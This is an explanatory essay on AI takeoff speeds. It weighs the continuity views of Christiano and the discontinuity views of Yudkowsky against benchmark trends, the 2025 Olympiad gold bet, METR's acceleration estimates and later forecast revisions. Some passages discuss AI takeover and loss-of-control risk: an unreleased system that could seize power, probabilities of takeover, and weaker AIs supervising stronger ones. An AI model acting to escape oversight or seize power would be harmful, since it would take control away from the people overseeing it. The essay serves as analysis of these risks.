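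Old tests also stop showing improvement. Before GPT-5 came out, o3 had reached 93% on MMLU and o4-mini 99% on HumanEval, a programming test, so neither test had much room to show a gain. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a similar problem with Mythos Preview. Todd estimated from the model's other scores that its 50% time horizon was around 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's collection takes 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that is more than five months of progress that METR's tasks couldn't measure reliably.

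Restricted access makes a model harder to place on a trend. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so it isn't obvious which release date to use. Todd described the model as six months of progress in two, or in three if its full release took another month, which puts it either four or three months ahead of trend. Outsiders also had fewer chances to test it. AISI had found Mythos Preview well above trend on cybersecurity tasks, but Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* argues that other tests put it much closer to it. Its score on a Microsoft benchmark was almost exactly what the earlier trend predicted.

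If a company starts waiting longer to release its models, the public may not notice that its progress has sped up. Suppose a company has always released each model as soon as it was finished, and then doubles its pace from 15 points a year to 30. It also becomes more cautious and starts holding models back, so that by the end of the year its newest public model is one it finished six months earlier. That model is only 15 points better than the one it released at the start of the year, so the public sees the same yearly gain as before.

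### Does a jump inside one company count?

If only a company's own staff can see a jump in capability, the public trend won't show it until a release, and perhaps not even then. People who worry about a sudden takeoff still have a strong reason to count it as a discontinuity, since a system that can do research or seize power could do so without being released.

Christiano's argument is about what people can build, so a sudden jump between unreleased models would count against him too. But he could fairly ask that a new Anthropic model be compared with the company's earlier private models. If each unreleased model is only modestly better than the one before, progress has been continuous, even if the public later goes straight from a much weaker model to the last of them.

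SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* is closer to Yudkowsky's view. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and says that each brought a "step-function increase in model utility". One laboratory jumps ahead with new research, and the others work out what it did and catch up. On this view, a single trend line through all the leading models hides the steps that matter. The scores for o1 give this some support, since o1 was much further ahead of OpenAI's earlier models than of the frontier as a whole.

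How much a private jump matters depends on what the company does with the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes models that are only unreleased from models that do privileged work inside a laboratory, such as doing AI research, producing training data and testing other models. A model that does research may speed up all later development, which an idle model does not do, although a thief could still misuse it.

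Progress inside a company can therefore be continuous without giving the public the warning that makes continuity valuable, because the company's staff can study each slightly weaker system but governments and outside researchers can't. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish said that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the laboratories. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may help a little, since they all require developers to report on the risks of using their models internally.

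### Checks that outsiders can make

Dating models by when they finished training removes most of the effect of release schedules. Amodei compared DeepSeek's model with Sonnet this way. He put Sonnet's training 9 to 12 months before his essay and DeepSeek's in November or December 2024, which gave him a gap of 7 to 10 months. Their release dates are only about six months apart.

The end of training can be hard to date, though. In the GPT-4 announcement, which Willison (2023) quotes, OpenAI said it had spent six months aligning the model, partly using lessons from ChatGPT. The GPT-4 released in March 2023 was therefore better in some ways than the model that finished training in August 2022. Since companies often don't disclose these dates, the safest approach is to date every model by the same rule and never compare one model's training date with another's release date.

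Including internal models also helps, but that usually requires the company's cooperation. Without it, outsiders can still calculate how much a hidden lead could distort the public trend. If public models improve at twice the usual rate for a year, they make two years of normal progress. Release timing alone could explain this only if the delay between training and release shrank by 12 months. GPT-4's entire delay was about seven months, so a speedup that lasts a year is probably real. One that lasts three months is much less convincing, because cutting the delay by three months would be enough to produce it.

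Comparing results with forecasts recorded beforehand guards against hindsight, because almost any result can look on trend if you choose the trend afterwards. Amodei published his case about DeepSeek only after the market had fallen. A useful forecast gives a number and a date, and specifies whether unreleased models count. Greenblatt's range of 1.15 to 1.3 was precise enough to test. METR's best estimate was far above that range, although METR also said that a true figure of 1.3 wouldn't surprise it.

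## Whose predictions have held up since 2019?

Few predictions about takeoff are as easy to check as Greenblatt's. A prediction can test continuity against discontinuity only if its author recorded it before the event, other people can check it, and the two sides expected different outcomes.

Most of the famous claims fail at least one of these conditions. Soares gave no date for his sharp left turn, and Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over AlphaGo and GPT-3 only after seeing the results. The last condition is the hardest to meet. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everybody suddenly dies, so their forecasts for the years before that are almost the same.

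In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recalls that he and Yudkowsky also looked for a bet on something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano could make a surprising prediction too, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky had named three events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and a world economy that doubles within four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and he didn't expect that much spending until after people had faced the main danger from AI.

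Christiano offered a bet on economic growth in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years before 2045 in which automation makes the world economy grow by more than 10% a year. Four years of 10% growth would enlarge the economy by 46%, well short of a doubling. But Yudkowsky could win before 2045 only if the world looked likely to end too soon for four more years of growth, and Christiano admitted this made the bet unsatisfying.

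On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Christiano's four-year doubling would come first fell by about four points to 69% after the debate. In a small survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7. No prediction had come true or failed in the meantime, so these shifts reflect only which side argued more persuasively.

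### The Olympiad bet

The one formal test concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days, and about 8% win gold.

In November 2021, Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano at first thought 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Christiano published the terms of their bet in February 2022.

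| Event, in any year from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before that year's contest can win gold | Below 8% | Above 16% |
| Such an AI can solve the hardest problem | Below 4% | No figure |

The "hardest problem" was normally problem 6. Problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Christiano thought an AI was more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, because it would have several tries and most of the problems might suit machines in one of those years. He put the chance of bronze or silver at perhaps 20% and said that neither would count in Yudkowsky's favor.

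Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the equivalent of a silver medal. They solved four problems, but they took two to three days, and experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano added rules on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language but would get no partial credit. It had to keep to the contest's time limit, and its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems or make a hundred attempts and report the best. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which would allow an attempt after the contest. Christiano said he would have given that version a probability of about 10%.

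In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's result. Willison quotes OpenAI's announcement, which came two days earlier.

| Condition | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Enough complete solutions for gold | Yes: five solutions and 35 points, exactly the threshold, graded by IMO coordinators | Yes: the same five problems and score, graded by three former medallists |
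| Contest time limit | Yes, by the company's account | Yes, by the company's account |
| No adjustment after seeing the problems | No independent check | No independent check |
| Hardest problem | Not solved | Not solved |

The IMO confirmed that Google DeepMind's answers were correct but did not examine the system that produced them. Christiano had promised to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and to give developers the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week. According to a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano confirmed the result and the market paid out.

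Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls the outcome not very clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem, and AI did not solve it. But Christiano had also given a separate probability for gold, and Yudkowsky won on that question.

### How much should the result change anyone's mind?

The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what happened:

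likelihood ratio = 16% ÷ 8% = 2

Somebody who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight (67% against 33%), and somebody who had favoured Christiano by four to one should now favour him by two to one. Doubling the odds amounts to one *bit* of evidence, which is what Christiano had agreed in advance to award Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted in Christiano's favour by a factor of 92% ÷ 84%, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

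Christiano had also written that gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on smooth scaling. If he gave gold an 8% chance and would then consider a hard takeoff 50% likely, he gave 4% to both happening. That means he thought gold was a little over twice as likely if the world was heading for a hard takeoff (4 ÷ 30, or 13%) as if it wasn't (4 ÷ 70, or 6%).

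Even a one-bit update toward Yudkowsky may be too much. A commenter proposed multiplying his weight by 1.05 instead of 2, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano replied that it would be reasonable not to update much. Yudkowsky got his figure by doubling someone else's forecast, not from his theory of intelligence. Another commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, and they didn't need to believe in a sudden takeoff to do so.

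Christiano had said the bet would leave questions open because there was almost no trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in proving theorems by machine, and the skill had little economic value. His argument for smooth progress applies to crowded, profitable fields, so a surprise in theorem proving is weak evidence against it.

The gold medals don't look like a jump in ability, either. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* says that the best general language models could already solve two of the six problems on the 2025 United States olympiad, which is about as hard as the IMO. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five problems that the AIs solved were rated between 5 and 25, and Google had announced in May that an earlier version of its system had solved a problem rated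 30. The sixth IMO problem was rated 50, a level that only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000, and none of the AIs even found the right answer to it.

An olympiad normally has two hard problems, but the 2025 olympiad had only one, and the same systems might have missed gold if there had been a second. The clearest advance was in reliability, since the models could submit only one proof for each problem and made no logical mistakes in the five they solved.

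The timing did surprise most forecasters. According to figures quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the median forecast in July 2021 was that an AI would win gold in 2043. That moved to 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier set of problems, by July 2025.

The gold medal was less surprising to people who followed time horizons. Contestants have an average of an hour and a half for each problem, and the mathematician David White pointed out that METR's trend had AI completing tasks of that length at about the time it won gold. Forecasters couldn't have used this trend in 2021, because METR hadn't published it yet. But it suggests that AI was following a steep trend they had missed, rather than breaking from one.

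### Investment, rivals and early self-improvement

In their 2021 conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed at length a scenario in which the world invests hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in AI. Christiano expected this, while Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical because he thought regulation would keep the best products off the market. Investment has since reached that scale, so Christiano did better on this point, though neither treated it as central to their dispute.

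Christiano also predicted that heavy investment would make surprises like AlphaGo much rarer. That has held up fairly well so far. AlphaGo was perhaps five to eight years ahead of its trend. In the much better funded field of language models, o1 was seven or eight months ahead on the ECI, and Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead on Anthropic's own index. The ARC puzzles are the main exception. The comparison also somewhat overstates how well Christiano's prediction has done, because AI now improves more in a month than it did in 2015.

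He also expected many developers to be close behind one another, and this has held up, with a median lead of about seven weeks at the frontier. Hanson was partly right too. In 2008 he expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies and no single moment stands out. Many groups have contributed, but he expected the process to take decades or centuries and to begin with uploaded human brains, and machine learning has advanced far faster than uploading.

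One disagreement from 2021 has become easier to check. Christiano argued that AI would speed up AI research slightly, then significantly, and only later radically. Yudkowsky thought that mediocre self-improvement might last only a month or an hour. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI was responsible for most of a roughly twofold speed-up there by October 2026, mainly by assisting people. Other evidence of a smaller speed-up goes back months. The intermediate stage has therefore lasted much longer than an hour and probably longer than a month. Yudkowsky could answer that an assistant to human researchers isn't yet mediocre at *self*-improvement, and that the period he described begins only when AI can do the research without them.

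The evidence on general ability is harder to judge. Language models have become more general over many releases, as Christiano expected, and no system has suddenly mastered a wide range of new fields in the way Soares described. Soares would reply that this jump is still to come.

The same goes for economic growth. Yudkowsky expected world output to grow at its usual rate until the end, and it has not come close to doubling in four years. Christiano didn't expect it to have done so by now. Yudkowsky has also said, seriously, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, but nobody can check this until the average person can buy one.

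### Fast progress without a jump

Kokotajlo has made some of the most detailed forecasts of fast progress. His 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* describes each year up to 2026. It predicted that people would enjoy talking to chatbots by 2023, while intellectuals dismissed them as shallow, and that AI assistants would become widespread in 2026. Both were good predictions for a time when few people had used a language model. Kokotajlo underestimated progress in the negotiation game Diplomacy, expecting AI to match human experts in 2025. Meta's program Cicero ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. But the story ends before any takeoff, so Yudkowsky and Christiano could both have accepted most of it.

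*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over more and more of AI research and progress accelerates without a sudden leap. When Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025, they found that the measurable quantities had moved at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, at which two years of the scenario would take three. Most of the descriptive predictions were roughly on schedule.

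The next error was in the other direction. Kokotajlo had expected benchmark trends to slow, if anything, and had given only about a 4% chance to the sort of acceleration that appeared in 2026. Greenblatt's forecast was also too low.

Events that a good forecaster considers 4% likely should happen one time in 25, so one such miss doesn't discredit Kokotajlo. It would count for more if a rival had given the same acceleration a 20% chance in advance. The likelihood ratio would then be 5, which is stronger evidence than the Olympiad bet supplied. METR's estimate falls to 1.1 under some methods, which would make Greenblatt's range of 1.15 to 1.3 slightly too high.

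In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts, largely because of METR's report. Lifland moved his median date for a *superhuman AI researcher*, which can take over AI research but perhaps not other work, from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of a *top-expert-dominating AI*, which could automate all white-collar jobs, arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster.

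The group calculates that if METR's figures are right, AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario. This doesn't invalidate the earlier grade, which covered a different year and mostly different quantities.

The median changed by three years after one report, which also shows that the earlier date had little value as a precise forecast. Such dates depend heavily on how quickly the forecaster assumes progress will accelerate. Christiano, too, now expects very rapid progress soon.

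The forecasters made these revisions because they had underestimated how fast progress would accelerate. They still expect AI to pass through intermediate stages, only sooner, so none of them has conceded that progress will be discontinuous.

### The scorecard

| Claim | Date | Outcome by November 2026 | Which view it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025: Yudkowsky above 16%, Christiano below 8% | 2021–22 | Two companies reached gold in July 2025 | Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, but weak evidence about jumps |
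| AI solves the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025: Christiano below 4% | 2022 | No system solved it in 2025 | Christiano, very slightly |
| Heavy investment makes large jumps rarer (Christiano) | 2021 | Jumps of months on general measures, a larger one on the ARC puzzles | Continuity |
| Many inventors, gradual change over decades, uploaded brains first (Hanson) | 2008 | Many developers, but much faster progress and no uploads | Continuity on the number of developers only |
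| Mediocre self-improvement lasts a month or an hour (Yudkowsky) | 2021 | AI has assisted research substantially for months | Continuity, if assistance counts |
| Abilities generalise in a sharp left turn (Soares) | 2022 | Not seen, and no date given | Neither yet |
| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one (Christiano) | 2018 | Neither has happened | Neither yet |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* (Kokotajlo) | 2021 | Right about chatbots, late on Diplomacy | Fast progress, compatible with both views |
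| *AI 2027* | 2025 | About two-thirds of the predicted pace in 2025, ahead on AI's help with research in 2026 | Fast continuous progress, with wrong speeds |
| Little or modest acceleration in 2026 (Kokotajlo, Greenblatt) | Before METR's report | Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, by METR's estimate | A trend break, not a jump |

Christiano has predicted the course of AI development better than Yudkowsky so far, but Yudkowsky did better on the one question where both gave a number. People who expected fast progress predicted its direction well but its timing badly, with some predictions too early and others too late.

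### The part nobody has reached

All of these results come from the period before AI reaches human-level general ability. Yudkowsky's most important prediction and Christiano's claim that growth will accelerate in stages are both about what happens at that point and afterward. Even a perfect record of predictions about chatbots, investment and contest problems would be only indirect evidence about either.

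Mathematics offers the closest thing to a test of whether AI will reach superhuman ability gradually or in a jump. AI reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 with days of computing, and gold-medal level in 2025 within the time limit. In September 2026, it achieved nearly a full score on Epoch AI's hardest research-level problems. It went from the level of a very good school-age competitor to that of a specialist in a little over two years, which is extremely fast, but observers could have followed its progress through several weaker systems along the way.

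Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because developers can check many answers automatically. A system that has surpassed people at mathematics still depends on them for other work, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned about an AI that no longer depends on people for anything, including research on its successors.

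## How has the question changed since 2020, and why is it unsettled?

In 2008, Yudkowsky considered recursive self-improvement the biggest of many reasons to expect a sudden takeoff. He later treated it as one part of a broader question about how quickly an AI's abilities could grow. Other researchers used to ask whether capability would jump once AI could do research on its own successors. Many now ask how much AI will speed up research before then, and whether the acceleration will be self-reinforcing.

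### From a jump to a rate

In February 2018, Christiano and Grace each published an essay disputing the usual arguments for a sudden takeoff. The essays shifted the burden of proof to people who expected a jump. In an assessment for AI Impacts, Grace found the arguments that AGI would differ from other technologies "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

Fourteen months later, a reader on an online forum asked where the rebuttals were, and was taking the idea of a sudden takeoff less seriously the longer nobody answered. Bensinger replied that he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky and Soares, still disagreed with Christiano but hadn't had time to write a full response. In what he called an unfair caricature, he compared the dispute to two people in the early 20th century arguing about a bomb based on a chain reaction, when neither understands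 nuclear physics. One imagines improved TNT and the other a small Sun, so they disagree about how big an improvement the bomb will be, and the history of explosives won't help them much. Bensinger thought the real disagreement was about what AGI would be like.

Another reply suggested that a takeoff could be abrupt in practice even if the underlying progress is continuous. Developers release new systems at intervals, and if progress is steep enough near the human level, a two-month lead might be enough to give a project a decisive advantage.

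In 2020, Sammy Martin pointed out that the old argument for an intelligence explosion shows only that progress must be very fast once AI matches people at everything, including AI research. It doesn't show how progress would speed up from today's pace to that one. Christiano had said in an interview that AI safety researchers roughly agreed about what would happen at the human level and mainly disagreed about what would happen before it.

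Martin also noticed that a continuous takeoff should arrive sooner, other things being equal, because AI starts to help with research earlier. Suppose human-level AI is ten years of research away at today's pace. It arrives in ten years if AI gives no help before then, but in a little over four if AI's help makes the pace rise smoothly, doubling every two years.

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) distinguished two hypotheses that people often call "hard takeoff". The first is *sudden emergence*, which the wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes as a series of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a jump to extremely capable ones. The second is an *explosive aftermath*, in which progress explodes after AGI arrives. Either could happen without the other. In *AI 2027*, AGI arrives gradually and an explosion follows. Sudden emergence would occur without an explosion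 if one missing idea produced human-level AI in a single step but every later improvement had to wait for a new chip factory.

The 2021 conversations between Yudkowsky, Christiano, Ngo, Cotra, Shah and others produced many analogies and little agreement, but also some numerical forecasts. In the discussion that followed, Christiano said he expected human researchers to double the efficiency of AI about once a year. By the time AI did most of the work, he expected a doubling perhaps every six months, with later doublings coming faster still. He thought the pace would change so little at first because AI would take over from people when it was about as fast as they were. If it were much faster, it would have taken over earlier.

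A reader complained that Christiano kept describing smooth change and Yudkowsky separate stages, as though one ruled out the other. The reader proposed a simple equation that has both:

rate of improvement = *h* + *r* × *a*

Here *a* is the quality of the AI, *h* is what people contribute and *r* is how strongly AI contributes to its own improvement. Quality rises in almost a straight line at first, while people contribute most of the improvement, and exponentially later. Suppose quality starts at zero, people add one point a month and *r* is 0.1. After about seven months, AI contributes as much as people do, so progress is twice as fast as at the start. The pace keeps doubling about every seven months, but it rises smoothly throughout, with no threshold between the two stages.

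Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy turned a yes-or-no question into one about rates. In his model, the length of a takeoff depends on how much more effective compute developers need to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, and on how quickly effective compute grows. His estimates of a 10,000-fold gap and a three-year takeoff imply average growth of about 22-fold a year. Somebody who thinks general intelligence has a simple core could put the gap at twofold, which would take less than three months to close at the same growth rate. A millionfold gap would take four and a half years. Davidson's framework can therefore represent both camps if more compute is enough to close the gap, but it can't easily represent the possibility that closing it requires an idea that no amount of compute would supply.

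Since *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, forecasters have concentrated on the part of Davidson's model in which AI speeds up AI research. METR's work at Anthropic has begun to quantify this speedup. This has made the competing claims easier to test, but researchers who track only how fast existing methods improve might miss a new kind of AI, such as the one Byrnes expects.

### Does Christiano's forecast fit his 2018 view?

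Christiano remains the best-known defender of continuity, and now expects superintelligence sooner than many people who once argued for a jump do. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than 1%. A week earlier, in the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he had called the risk within three years high, and compared it to a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

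His one-in-three chance is about a date, unlike the similar chance he once gave to a fast takeoff, which was about the shape of progress.

The mechanism he describes is still gradual, with AI doing more and more of AI development, but his 2021 numbers allow for a takeoff within a year. Suppose efficiency is doubling every six months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. If each takes 70% as long, it takes 20 months. Physical limits would end the series after a finite number of doublings, but a great deal could happen first. He had expected the twofold pace when AI was doing most of the research, but METR found about that much acceleration at Anthropic while AI was mainly assisting people.

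Christiano's predictions about speed have been less accurate. In 2018, he expected AI that could make the world economy grow by 50% a year to arrive years before AI that could make it grow by 100%. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as saying that he is happy with many of his old predictions, but that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated".

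His test of world output might also fail if superintelligence arrived by late 2027. If output first doubles within a single year in 2029, it would have to double over the four years from 2025 to 2028 for the test to succeed. With growth of 3% in each of the first three years, that would take growth of 83% in 2028. If the first one-year doubling doesn't come until 2031, growth of 3% in 2027 and about 25% in each of the next three years would be enough. So his test could still succeed, but only if the economy takes a few years to absorb superintelligence.

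The new forecast fits Christiano's claim that weaker systems come first, but it fits less well with his expectation that people would live with them for years.

This is also why continuity no longer implies safety. Martin argued in 2020 that people could use weaker AIs to supervise slightly stronger ones in a continuous takeoff, even a fast one, but probably not across a large jump. That requires somebody to test each step. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks ten years of AI progress could happen in one. At the frontier's recent pace of 16 points a year on the ECI, each new top system scores about 2 points higher than the last. At ten times that pace, the frontier would gain more than 21 points in the usual seven weeks between top systems, nearly as much as it gained between GPT-5 and November 2026. To keep the steps at 2 points, developers would have to finish and test a new system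 every five days.

### How each side can read the same observations

| Observation | Continuous reading | Discontinuous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Error falls smoothly, and most abilities have weaker versions | Error can fall smoothly while an important ability appears abruptly |
| Reasoning models | o1 was only months ahead of trend, and rivals soon caught up | A new method changed a trend that people had trusted |
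| The 2026 acceleration | AI speeds up research moderately before it does so radically | AI is approaching a threshold, and the real leap comes after it |

The two sides can agree on every score behind this table, but they disagree about why the scores rise and what will happen next, which seems to be common in arguments about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the reasoning behind them from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk that it compared. The speakers seldom disagreed about present facts, and most of their differences were about forecasts or cause and effect.

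One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence. They agreed about what AI can do today, but not about how quickly it will improve or whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun also assumed that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, which is close to Christiano's argument from competition. The study covers AI risk in general, and podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts. But the result suggests that more agreement about current AI wouldn't by itself end the dispute over takeoff.

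### Does general intelligence have a simple core?

A reader of the 2021 conversations compared Yudkowsky's idea of AGI to a steam locomotive with a part missing. People can push it at walking pace, but once somebody adds the part, it accelerates to 100 kilometres an hour. Asking how it behaves at 20 makes little sense, because by then it is already on its way to 100. Another reader answered that the early steam engines were weak. They wasted most of their fuel and could only pump water, and it took a series of inventions to make an engine that could move its own weight. Yudkowsky's defenders could reply that the first AGI might be weak compared with later ones but still powerful enough to change the world.

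Martin suggested listing the missing abilities and asking how useful an AI would be with all but one of them. He borrowed a list from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: human-like understanding of language, cumulative learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own thinking. Language models have since become very good at understanding language. They remain poor at cumulative learning, yet they solve research problems in mathematics and bring in billions of dollars, which favours Christiano's view. But in most research they still work with people, so somebody could object that people are supplying the abilities the models lack.

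Another candidate for a simple core is knowing how to learn. In one reply to the 2019 call for rebuttals, the author imagined copying a person's mind many times and giving the copies a thousand years to read the internet. Copies of a 12-year-old would probably achieve little, because they couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones or organise their work, but copies of the same person at 19 might achieve an enormous amount. The author thought there could be a fairly sharp threshold somewhere in between.

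Time horizons give a rough test of this idea. If there is a sharp threshold, they might jump from an hour to practically unlimited in one release. So far they have grown by repeated doublings, although METR's longest task takes only 30 hours. Experiments can therefore help settle the disagreement. The most useful would track how a system's other abilities change when it gains one it lacked, especially cumulative learning.

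### Which past cases are the right comparison?

Shah suggested that the chance of a jump near the human level might be as low as 5%. A reader of *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* objected, having found far more big discontinuities in a sample of 50 technologies. The summary of that work gives a rate of 24%, which would be about 12 of the 50. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, so 5% would still be too low for technology in general. Shah's lower figure depends on his reasons for thinking AI is different, and a larger sample of old technologies wouldn't show whether those reasons are right.

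The type of jump matters too. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about six times as high as anything people had launched before, but it had little military value. Aeroplanes had improved for years before one could cross the Atlantic non-stop, and the first that could was much faster than any ship. o3's result on the ARC puzzles resembles the gun because the model was only slightly ahead on general measures. An AI that suddenly no longer needed people might resemble the flight.

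In his second lecture, Christiano argued that AI had brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning progressed in the same way, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but it also attracts more money and attention. The comparison with mathematics is more useful than those with aeroplanes or bombs, because researchers can check whether AI's progress is equally abrupt in each new field it enters. They would learn most from fields where experiments are slow and expensive, as they often are in machine learning.

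### Which measure matters?

The measures differ even for the past year. In his lecture, Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take people around ten hours. According to Infobae, AI went from completing fewer than 2% of them acceptably to about 40% within a year. Over roughly the same period, the ECI showed fast but fairly regular progress. Revenue suggested a different trend from either, and part of Patel's interview with Christiano was about why revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that AI progress had doubled.

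OpenAI has proposed another measure, the *perplexity* of its base models over time, which it has published, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 8 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The measure is hard to saturate and doesn't depend on choosing a set of tasks. But base models haven't yet had reinforcement learning, so their perplexity would miss much of the gain from reasoning models. Yudkowsky could also repeat his old objection that a quantity may improve smoothly while the abilities people care about do not.

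Evidence can settle part of this. Researchers can check which measure gave the earliest and most accurate warning of a specific event, such as the first complete network attack in AISI's simulations, but no experiment can show that such attacks matter more than economic growth. Kokotajlo cares about when people lose the ability to reduce the risk, while someone planning for unemployment will reasonably watch a different measure.

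### Will the trends hold once AI does the research?

The clearest recent discussion of this question is *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. Patel asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo said more than 50%, and Erdil said about 20%.

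Erdil said that the main difference was how likely each of them thought a *software-only singularity* was. In this scenario, AI keeps improving AI through many tenfold gains, even though computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. This might bring ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thought the evidence was too weak to support a higher estimate. His median date for full automation is 2040.

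Kokotajlo thinks it's slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate a lot after that, though he isn't certain, and thinks current weaknesses such as needing too much data would disappear fairly quickly.

Neither argument depends on a single system leaping ahead of its predecessor. The two sides disagree about rates, specifically how strong the feedback is and how long it can last. Their views are also closer than their median dates suggest. Moving Erdil from 20% to 50%, or from odds of one to four to even odds, would take evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. That is two bits of evidence, twice what Yudkowsky won from Christiano over the Olympiad.

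Christiano has already changed his estimate by about half that amount. According to Infobae, he said in his lecture that he now put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, which doubles the odds. He added that he had low confidence in the data.

Past trends alone can't settle the question, because people did most of the research that produced them. Those trends reflect both ideas getting harder to find and rapid growth in the number of researchers and chips. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and the doublings continued only because companies hired them. AI could supply many more researchers, but not necessarily the computing power for their experiments.

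The most relevant evidence would show how quickly software improves when computing power stays the same. Erdil should move towards Kokotajlo's view if software keeps improving faster as AI takes on more of the work, and Kokotajlo should move towards Erdil's if that acceleration disappears whenever computing power is short. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so success at either task would fit both views and wouldn't help much to settle the disagreement.

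### Do the views differ before the final stage?

Ordinary progress can't refute the view that progress will stay ordinary until a sudden leap. One reader of Martin's essay doubted that continuity was a real property of events at all, because even if a program gained total power within a millisecond, somebody could call the process continuous but very fast. Martin answered that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is more useful for prediction than for describing the past, because it concerns whether existing trends will continue.

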